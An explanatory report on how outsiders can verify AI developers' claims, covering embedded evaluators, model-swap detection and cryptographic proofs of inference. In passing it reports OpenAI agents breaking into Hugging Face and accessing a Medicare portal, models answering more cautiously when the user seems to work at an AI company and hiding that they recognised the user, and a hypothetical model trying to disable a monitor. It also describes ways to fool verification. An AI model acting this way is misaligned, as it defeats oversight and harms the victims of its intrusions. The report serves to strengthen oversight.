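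A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the sort of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has after a crash. OpenAI has since promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but an evaluator whose text the company can edit would still lack editorial independence.

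### When the victim's logs raise no alarm

Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself, so the public heard about the attack three days after it ended and learned whose agents were responsible five days after that. The Australian government waited much longer to learn that OpenAI's agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew by August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

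At least 72 days therefore passed between the access and the report. OpenAI did not know about the access for the first month or more. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. If nothing in the portal's own logs triggered an alert, officials had no reason to search them before OpenAI's report arrived. By then, any logs of the access that the portal routinely deleted after 60 days would have been gone.

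## Outside evaluators with their own access to the model

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could read what OpenAI's agents had written, but they could not query the model behind most of those agents. An evaluator with query access can keep its own record of the model's answers, which the public can then compare with the developer's account of how the model behaves.

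### What a second asker adds

A developer and an outside evaluator can honestly report different results from the same model, so a contradiction between them does not show that one is lying. Suppose the model refuses a certain question 70% of the time, and each of them asks it once. The chance that the developer gets a refusal and the evaluator an answer is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The reverse is equally likely, so the two disagree 42% of the time.

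Agreement doesn't prove much either. If the developer had made up the model's refusal, an evaluator who asked the model once would still have "confirmed" it 70% of the time.

The comparison is more useful when both sides ask many times. Suppose the developer reports 20 refusals in 20 attempts, while the evaluator gets 14 refusals and 6 answers. If both were questioning the same model in the same way, all six answers would go to the evaluator only about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The developer may have misreported its results, or the evaluator may have reached a different version of the model.

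### What makes an evaluator independent

An outside evaluator's report of what a model said is most useful if the evaluator has its own credentials. If it logs in through an account the developer lends it, the developer can withdraw that account after an awkward result. The evaluator should also be free to publish what it finds, since otherwise the public may hear only the results the developer likes.

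The developer should also be unable to single out the evaluator's traffic for special treatment. The model itself may react to who is asking. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

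Finally, the evaluator needs some assurance that it is reaching the model other people use, which is hard to get while staying anonymous. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account looks like any other user, but it can't see which model is answering or reach unreleased ones. Working inside the company lets an evaluator see much more, but the company then knows who is asking.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company queried the other's models itself and had no reason to make the other look good. But they tested only publicly released models, which outsiders could already query.

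### Claude Fable 5: two models under one name

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Several testing organisations could query it but said they couldn't fully evaluate it, according to The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*.

Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models, and kept flagged prompts from reaching Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had replied. Most testers used the API, the interface through which programs query a model. It returned a refusal for each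 flagged prompt, which the tester could then retry on Opus 4.8.

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run test suites on commercial models, Agents' Last Exam consists of long tasks for AI agents, and the ARC Prize Foundation sets abstract reasoning puzzles.

| Tester | How often Fable 5 did not answer | What the tester did |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% of the tasks in its main index | Included Opus 4.8's answers in a blended score |
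| Vals AI | Nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions | Published one score with Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | Also scored separately the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Not tested | Declined to run its verified tests |

How much this matters depends on the share of diverted prompts. If Opus 4.8 answers 8% of the questions in a simple test, the blended score can differ from Fable 5's own score by at most 8 points. At 35%, the difference can reach 35 points. The Batch reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild existing programs, so a score published there under Fable 5's name would have measured only Opus 4.8.

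The effect is clearest in Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8's fallback answers included, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. Neither figure measures how well Fable 5 would have done if it had answered every question.

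On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The gap may be due to the weaker model, or the diverted tasks may have been harder.

The ARC Prize Foundation had a different objection. Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want its private questions kept. It said it would publish verified results if it could run the tests without giving Anthropic the questions. Shorter retention would reduce the exposure but not remove it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that anyone who tests a private model through its owner's API has to send the questions in readable form.

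Anthropic described the restrictions as safety measures. Andrew Ng, who founded the company that publishes The Batch, accepts that explanation for the limits on hacking and biological weapons, but he thinks Anthropic limited AI research to hinder competitors and used safety arguments to justify it. At first, Anthropic also silently weakened Fable 5's answers for users it detected doing research on language models. After a backlash, it agreed to tell users when it did this.

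Weakened answers are worse for testers than refusals. Testers can count refusals, but when they get a poor answer, they can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or Anthropic has weakened its answers.

A tester whose special account bypassed the classifiers would have measured a model that the public couldn't use, while a tester with an ordinary account measured a service that Anthropic could change at any time by adjusting the classifiers. Soon after the launch, the US government restricted exports of the model and Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 for all users worldwide, so for a while even testing with an ordinary account was impossible.

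### Identifying a model from its answers

Fable 5's testers could look for a refusal or a log entry. A company that secretly swaps models produces no refusal or log entry to find, so a tester with only query access has to detect the swap from the model's answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a *two-sample test*, a standard statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, then checks whether both sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source.

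For example, the tester asks the trusted copy and the service ten times each to name a fruit. The trusted copy returns "apple" seven times and "banana" three times, while the service returns "apple" twice and "banana" eight times. To check whether this could be chance, the tester pools the 20 replies and splits them at random into two groups of ten. A split at least this uneven comes up about 7% of the time, so this prompt alone doesn't settle the matter, but the same pattern over many prompts would. Longer replies rarely match word for word, so for those the tester measures how similar the texts are.

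Gao and colleagues tried the test on a range of altered models, using an average of about ten samples per prompt. Its median power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's own weights. Such a difference doesn't prove fraud, since a provider may have changed a setting by accident.

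Single-token fingerprints, a method from July 2026, require only one token of each reply. The fruit example works in much the same way, since the frequencies of one-word answers can distinguish two models. Services usually charge by the token, so this method is cheaper, and a tester can afford many more samples and could repeat the check every day.

Cai and colleagues found in a 2025 audit that text-only tests struggle to detect compressed copies of a model and providers that swap models for only some requests. If a provider diverts 10% of requests to a substitute model, only about one in ten of the evaluator's samples will come from it. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each word works better, but many services don't reveal them.

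All of these methods also need reference answers to compare with. For an open model such as Llama, the tester can download the weights and run a trusted copy. For a closed model, an outsider can usually only save the current answers and compare them with later ones. This can show that the service has changed, but not which version was genuine, and it can't detect a substitute that the company has served from the start. To rule out such a substitute, the company would have to supply a trusted copy or a cryptographic proof of which weights produced each reply.

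### The promise to let evaluators inside

Outsiders who test through an API also usually get access late. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 are often necessary, according to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

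More time would help only with risks that appear in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses a model. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, therefore wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Apollo hoped to become one, so it had an interest in the outcome.

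On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using embedded evaluators to verify that companies were slowing down AI development. He wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access".

Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published a letter with its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) recounts, they asked for:

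- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors
- unhindered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators with different specialities at each company

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and the companies choose their own evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told KPBS that the companies "can almost dictate terms to them".

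Critics doubted that evaluators could stay independent in this position. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors make friends with the staff and then find it harder to criticise the company. Yet he thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

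Money can cause similar problems. The first embedded partnership Anthropic announced was with Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has acknowledged that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Even an independent evaluator with full access may not produce useful results, a concern raised in Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that one reason is the lack of precise claims to check. Auditors normally use an accepted method to check a precise claim, but AI companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If an evaluator reads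 everything and announces that the risk is low, the public is relying on its judgment, and other experts can't improve on that judgment without seeing the evidence. Cotra has been in this position herself, as one of the three Hugging Face investigators.

Her argument applies less to simpler claims. To check whether a model refused a question on 3 March, an evaluator needs the logs, a reason to think they are complete and permission to publish the result, but not a theory of AI risk.

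### Why the companies limit access

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators are meant to resolve this by seeing the evidence and publishing their conclusions. Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture even from them. It fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

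These concerns are reasonable, but they are also convenient for the companies. The information a company most wants to protect, such as how it improved its models so quickly, can be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. Reuters reported that before the agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Amodei reserved the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged and security-sensitive information, but said Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Outsiders can't easily enforce this rule. If a company cuts a paragraph that is both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, readers can't tell which reason led to the cut.

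### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows the main terms.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams can | Its findings, with redactions in agreed categories |
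| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Evidence on whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of some of OpenAI's own safety tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
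| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest. Six of its employees have desks and company hardware, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see legally privileged information, model architecture or customer data, so METR could not use this access to check what Claude had told a particular customer. Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though banks don't choose their examiners and the company admits that the comparison is imperfect.

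A separate METR review shows how much a company can redact under such terms. Anthropic gave METR internal data from mid-August to late October and let it interview staff about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that the company's public August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this.

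According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show other companies how to go faster. He added that the review was separate from the embedded programme. To Anthropic's credit, the redactions did not suppress the criticism, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

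OpenAI's agreements are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its assessors can use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them. But METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and got an assessment of one training run, with a second assessment still under negotiation. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks and Apollo's pilot lasts four months. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised.

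The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

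Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely for being unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model repeatedly tried to disable a monitor in August, and Apollo finds no record of it. If OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it, but it can report that the company declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

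## FlashProve: proving which model wrote a reply

An evaluator inside a company can test a model for months and still not know whether customers are getting the same one. For a closed model, statistical tests can't determine this without the company's help. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve that attaches to a reply a mathematical proof of which model wrote it. Anyone with the question, the reply and a short public fingerprint of the model can check the proof on an ordinary computer, without the model's weights.

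Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) dates the release to 2 November, but Mint's *What is FlashProve?* dates the blog post to 3 November. The post warns of a model "secretly substituted in by a routing service for cost reasons" and of attackers who tamper with a reply on its way to the user, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

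### The steps of a proof

Running a trained model is called inference. A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* shows that a particular model gives a particular reply to a particular input, and reveals nothing else about the model's weights. The company that runs the model makes the proof, and an outsider, the *verifier*, checks it. There are five steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, which serves as the model's fingerprint.
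2. The company runs the model on the input and keeps every intermediate result.
3. It writes the run as equations. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and each multiplication gives an equation of the form A × B = C. The other steps become lookups in a fixed table.
4. It commits to the intermediate results, and the verifier checks the equations at random points.
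5. It mixes random numbers into the committed data, so that the values the verifier sees tell her nothing about the weights.

For the lookups in step 3, suppose one operation in the model turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. The table contains the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the company proves that each input to the operation appears in the table paired with its output. If the company claimed that −1 had become 1, it would need the pair (−1, 1), which the table doesn't contain.

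The company and the verifier don't have to communicate during step 4. A hash of everything the company has committed to so far determines the random points, so the company can't choose them, and changing any of the data would change the points. The company could keep trying different data in the hope of getting luckier points, but designers make the chance of success too small for this to be practical.

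### Freivalds' check

The verifier could check A × B = C by doing the multiplication again, but then checking would cost as much as running the model. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheaper way. Suppose a server returns this product, in which the bottom-right number of C should be 50:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
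```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and writes them as a column r. She then calculates:

- B × r = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)
- A × (B × r) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)
- C × r = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 51×3) = (104, 239)

If C were the true product, the last two results would be equal for any r. They differ, so she knows C is wrong without calculating A × B.

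She would have missed the error if her second random number had been 0, because she multiplies the wrong entry by that number. If she draws from the digits 0 to 9, this happens one time in ten. FlashProve does its arithmetic with about 2⁶⁴ different numbers, so a check that drew from all of them would miss a wrong product at most once in about 18 billion billion tries.

For matrices this small, the check takes more work than the ordinary method, 12 multiplications instead of 8. But for matrices with n rows and columns, the ordinary method needs n³ multiplications, while the check needs only 3n². At n = 4,096, a realistic size for a language model, the ordinary method needs about 69 billion multiplications and the check needs about 50 million, roughly 1,400 times fewer.

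### Checking numbers the verifier can't see

The verifier needs all three matrices to run Freivalds' check, and one of them contains the weights. Proof systems therefore apply the same idea, a random test that exposes almost any error, to numbers that the company has committed to but not shown. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, explains that FlashProve does this with Reed–Solomon codes, which spread a small error over a long list.

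Take the lists a = (3, 5) and b = (1, 1), and suppose the company falsely claims that their sum is c = (4, 7) instead of (4, 6). Two numbers determine a straight line, so the company has to continue each list along its line to eight positions:

```
position   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
a          3   5   7   9  11  13  15  17
b          1   1   1   1   1   1   1   1
a + b      4   6   8  10  12  14  16  18
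false c    4   7  10  13  16  19  22  25
```

One wrong number has become seven. The company puts the longer lists into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, and the verifier asks to see a few positions, each with an inclusion proof. Any two positions are enough to expose this error. Real systems use far longer lists, and curves instead of straight lines. They also have to test that each list follows such a curve, because otherwise the company could change a single position and hope the verifier didn't ask to see it.

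But two positions of list a are also enough to work out that it began with 3 and 5, which is a problem if those numbers are weights. The company can prevent this by adding a random third number to the list before extending it, which turns the line into a curve. If the verifier sees one later position, any starting pair is still possible. The company must add another random number for each further position she sees.

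The randomness in a commitment can therefore run out. Solberg gives FlashProve's limit as 688,127 batches of requests. At 24 requests per batch, the size Anthropic used in its tests, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the company has to make a new commitment.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tried FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only part of the network, about 17 billion parameters. The researchers converted a compressed copy of the model to calculate only with whole numbers.

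FlashProve used a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Committing to a model's weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The chip then produced proofs at about 110 tokens per second, or around 9 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens. At that speed, it would take nearly five years to prove all 16 million requests.

A verifier downloads 6.5 MB for the commitment and 18.78 MB for each proof, which is thousands of times the size of the text it covers. According to Help Net Security, checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds on one.

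The company has to do much more computation than the verifier. Making the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary processing on average, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Anthropic measured this against vLLM, a popular open program for serving models, which ran Maverick in an 8-bit number format on eight H100s. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison counts only the time vLLM took to read the same text as a prompt. Reading takes less chip time per token than writing a reply, because the chip can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. The multiple would be lower if the comparison also counted the time spent writing a long reply.

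These proving times are still a large improvement. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Infobae, citing Anthropic's report, says that a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick.

### What one proof covers

In Anthropic's main benchmark, each proof checked one generated token per request, establishing that it was the model's top choice given the text so far. A proof of the final word of "I can't help with that" doesn't authenticate the words before it. Ticong reports that the researchers also tried checking every token of a reply and measured no difference in speed. Solberg notes that this option uses a looser rule than requiring each token to be the model's top choice.

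FlashProve also doesn't check that the reply is complete. Solberg finds that a reply cut short passes as a shorter reply. Suppose the model wrote, "I can't give legal advice, but the deadline is usually 30 days." A company could show only the first five words, with a valid proof, and report that the model had refused.

Song points out that FlashProve makes no provision for hidden prompts or hidden reasoning, so the proof covers only an input that the verifier can see. If a company secretly told the model to decline a question, it could not normally prove that the model declines that question on its own. It would have to reveal the instruction, which the proof would then cover, or go without a proof. This helps outsiders, but a company that wants to keep its system prompt secret can't use FlashProve. The 1,024-token limit is another obstacle, because a commercial chatbot's system prompt alone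 can be longer than that.

The verifier also has to know which model the fingerprint belongs to. A company could commit to a cheap model, call it by the name of an expensive one, and attach a valid proof to every reply. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which most of the committed weights do nothing, so a nominally huge model costs little to run. Customers therefore need to get the fingerprint from someone they trust, as Ticong notes. An evaluator could provide it by demanding proofs during its tests and publishing the fingerprint with its results. Customers could then tell whether the model that answered them was the one the evaluator had tested.

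### Why ordinary replies don't match

Ordinary services calculate with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can depend on how busy the server is. The whole-number version of Maverick gives the same result every time, which a proof requires, but it isn't quite the model a service normally runs.

The researchers compared the two versions on 192 replies produced by ordinary serving, and none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. They scored these replies without making full proofs, so this tested the two versions' agreement, not the cryptography. According to Solberg, the whole-number model's top choice differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of Wikipedia text. If each token differed independently at the 6.8% rate, only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 would match completely. The true share is probably higher, because a model's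 own replies are more predictable to it than Wikipedia is, but zero matches out of 192 is unsurprising.

A mismatch is therefore not evidence that a company swapped models. An honest company would have to serve its customers the whole-number version to pass the strict rule reliably.

The alternative, looser rule accepts tokens that were not the top choice if they stay within set limits. Ticong warns that passing it doesn't establish how the text was generated. Suppose an employee replaces the model's answer with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Only the first word or two would be unlikely under the committed model, because the rest is easy to predict after "I'm sorry" and would score well. Whether the fake passes then depends on how loose the limits are at the start of a reply.

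### How far to trust the software

Anthropic's team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and hides the weights. This guarantee doesn't extend to the fast C++ verifier meant for daily use, which could still contain mistakes. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, and the two verifiers gave the same verdict on every test proof.

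Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. As with any theorem in Lean, someone has to read the statements and confirm that they express what the paper claims. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A sound verifier would still reject a false proof, but a bug in this program could leak a company's weights. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights, and this version does not address that risk.

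According to Enter.co's *FlashProve*, Anthropic credits its model Claude with finding the improvements that made the system faster. This is another reason for outside cryptographers to examine the system.

FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it hides their weights but not their architecture. Claude customers cannot currently get such a proof. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* relays a TechCrunch report that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. The public repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact.

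### Sable: exact proofs for open models

Sable, which Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai published in November 2026, covers more of each reply. Its proof checks every generated token, the stopping rule and, if the model picks words partly at random, those random choices. A company that cut the legal answer short after "advice" would fail the check, because the model did not stop there.

Sable, too, requires a whole-number version of the model, and its proofs are bit-exact, meaning they allow no deviation from that version. Arithmetic in proof systems wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. If a sum inside the model could wrap, a cheat could pass off 2 as 14. Sable's arithmetic wraps at about 2.1 billion, and some sums in a language model reach half of that. Solberg therefore derives limits for every equation to guarantee that nothing wraps.

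Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself, and Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of that length. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

Users would also notice a change in the model. Its top choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on general-knowledge and school mathematics benchmarks.

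Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. This rules Sable out for closed models such as Claude but doesn't matter when anyone can download the weights. Open weights also solve the fingerprint problem, since anyone can recompute the commitment from the published model. Even with open weights, the proofs are useful because a customer who can't afford the hardware to run a 32-billion-parameter model can check a proof on a laptop.

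### FlashProve-Next: proofs for services as they run

FlashProve-Next takes its name from Anthropic's system, but its author, Liang Song, is an independent researcher. His November 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed. He objects that the earlier systems prove something other than what services actually run, as the 192 mismatched replies illustrate. He adds that if an honest company can't produce a proof because the two versions disagree, the missing proof leaks a little information about the model's hidden calculations.

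FlashProve lets the company serve its model as usual. The company commits in advance to its weights, system prompt, number formats and rule for choosing words. Software records intermediate results while the model answers, and the company commits to these once the reply is finished. It then proves only a random sample of the steps, allowing for ordinary rounding error in each. The system prompt and any hidden reasoning stay secret, but the company can't change the committed prompt without being detected.

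The drawback is a large tolerance. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the words, in every reply and still pass. That tolerance is far too large for refusals, because changing "I can help with that" to "I can't help with that" replaces only one word in five. Song says the system isn't meant to stop small changes to a reply. He chose the defaults to catch a company that saves money by sending requests to a cheaper model, because that switch makes nearly every step wrong.

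A company can lower the tolerance by proving more samples. If half the steps are bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, so a cheat would almost certainly fail even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. If only 10% are bad, the same assurance takes 691 samples, and Song estimates that proving them would take 6.6 times as much work.

The experiments are also much smaller than Anthropic's. Song proved full replies from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and proving them took about 100 times as long as generating them. He suggests that a company commit to every reply but prove only a random 1%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, he proved a single component and did not connect it to the reply the service sent. In a test with reduced sampling, the verifier accepted the one honest proof and rejected all 13 attempts at cheating, including altered weights and a changed system prompt. This result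 is encouraging, but Song designed both the attacks and the defence, and parts of the security argument still lack a proof.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Designed to, but not fully proved |
| What the company must serve | Whole-number version for the strict rule | Whole-number version | Its normal service |
| What a proof checks | One token by default | The whole reply | A random sample of steps and tokens |
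| Secret system prompts | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion for full replies at the intended sampling |

### Replies the holder doesn't show

Suppose a company publishes a strict proof, covering every token, that its model refused question q. An outsider would then know that the committed model gives this reply to this input and that no employee or separate filter wrote it. The proof would not show that anyone asked the question on 3 March. Unless the company published a hash of the proof at the time, it could have made the proof in June.

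Strict proofs also make one kind of selection harder. A model that always takes its top choice of word gives one reply to each input, so the company can't ask the same question 20 times and keep the refusal. But it can reword the question. If it tries 50 wordings and the model refuses three, it can publish three valid proofs of refusal and leave out the 47 answers. Sable lets the model choose words randomly, but a number supplied by the customer determines those choices, so the company can't keep regenerating the reply until it gets one it likes. When a company questions its own model, it is also the customer and can try as many numbers as it likes, unless an outsider chooses the number.

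The uses that Anthropic suggests have the same weakness. According to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), a company could prove that a given AI model had approved its business plan. But an investor who checked the proof would not learn how many times the model had rejected the plan first. A regulator could require proofs that a company serves only approved models, as Enter.co describes. But every proof the regulator received might be valid even if the company also ran an unapproved model for its own staff and made no proofs for that model.

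## Tests run inside hardware that reports its own software

FlashProve's proofs don't depend on trusting any hardware, but they take far more chip time than ordinary processing. If outsiders are willing to trust a chip maker, the company can instead run its model in a *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, which takes less chip time than generating proofs. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator can't read or secretly change. The hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded there.

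### How attestation works

Suppose an outsider wants to know what software a company's server is running before she sends it question q.

1. The server starts in stages, such as the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the model. Before each stage runs, the machine hashes it, and a security chip mixes that hash into a running total.
2. The outsider sends a random number that she has just chosen.
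3. The chip signs the final total together with her number, using a private key that is supposed never to leave the hardware.
4. She checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, confirms that the number is hers, and compares the total with the published value for the software she expects.

The running total works like this:

```
total 1 = hash(0, firmware)
total 2 = hash(total 1, operating system)
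total 3 = hash(total 2, model program)
```

If the company changes one line of the operating system, totals 2 and 3 both change. Software that loads later can't restore the original totals, because the chip only lets software add to them.

The random number stops the company from reusing an old statement after switching software. The company could still get a fresh statement from a machine running the expected software and answer her questions from a different one. To prevent this, the enclave creates a key pair and includes the public key in the signed statement. She encrypts q with that public key, so only that enclave can decrypt it.

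The published value is useful only if she knows what the software does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running AI models in enclaves, suggests publishing the source code and using a build process that produces the same program every time. Reviewers can then build the program themselves and check that it matches. Without this check, whoever built it could have added something that isn't in the source code.

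### Whom the outsider has to trust

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to the enclaves on AMD's server chips, lists the parties a user still has to trust. One is AMD, which must keep its root keys secret and must not have built a back door into the chip. Another is whoever reviewed the software, because the chip will correctly report a program's hash even if the program has a back door.

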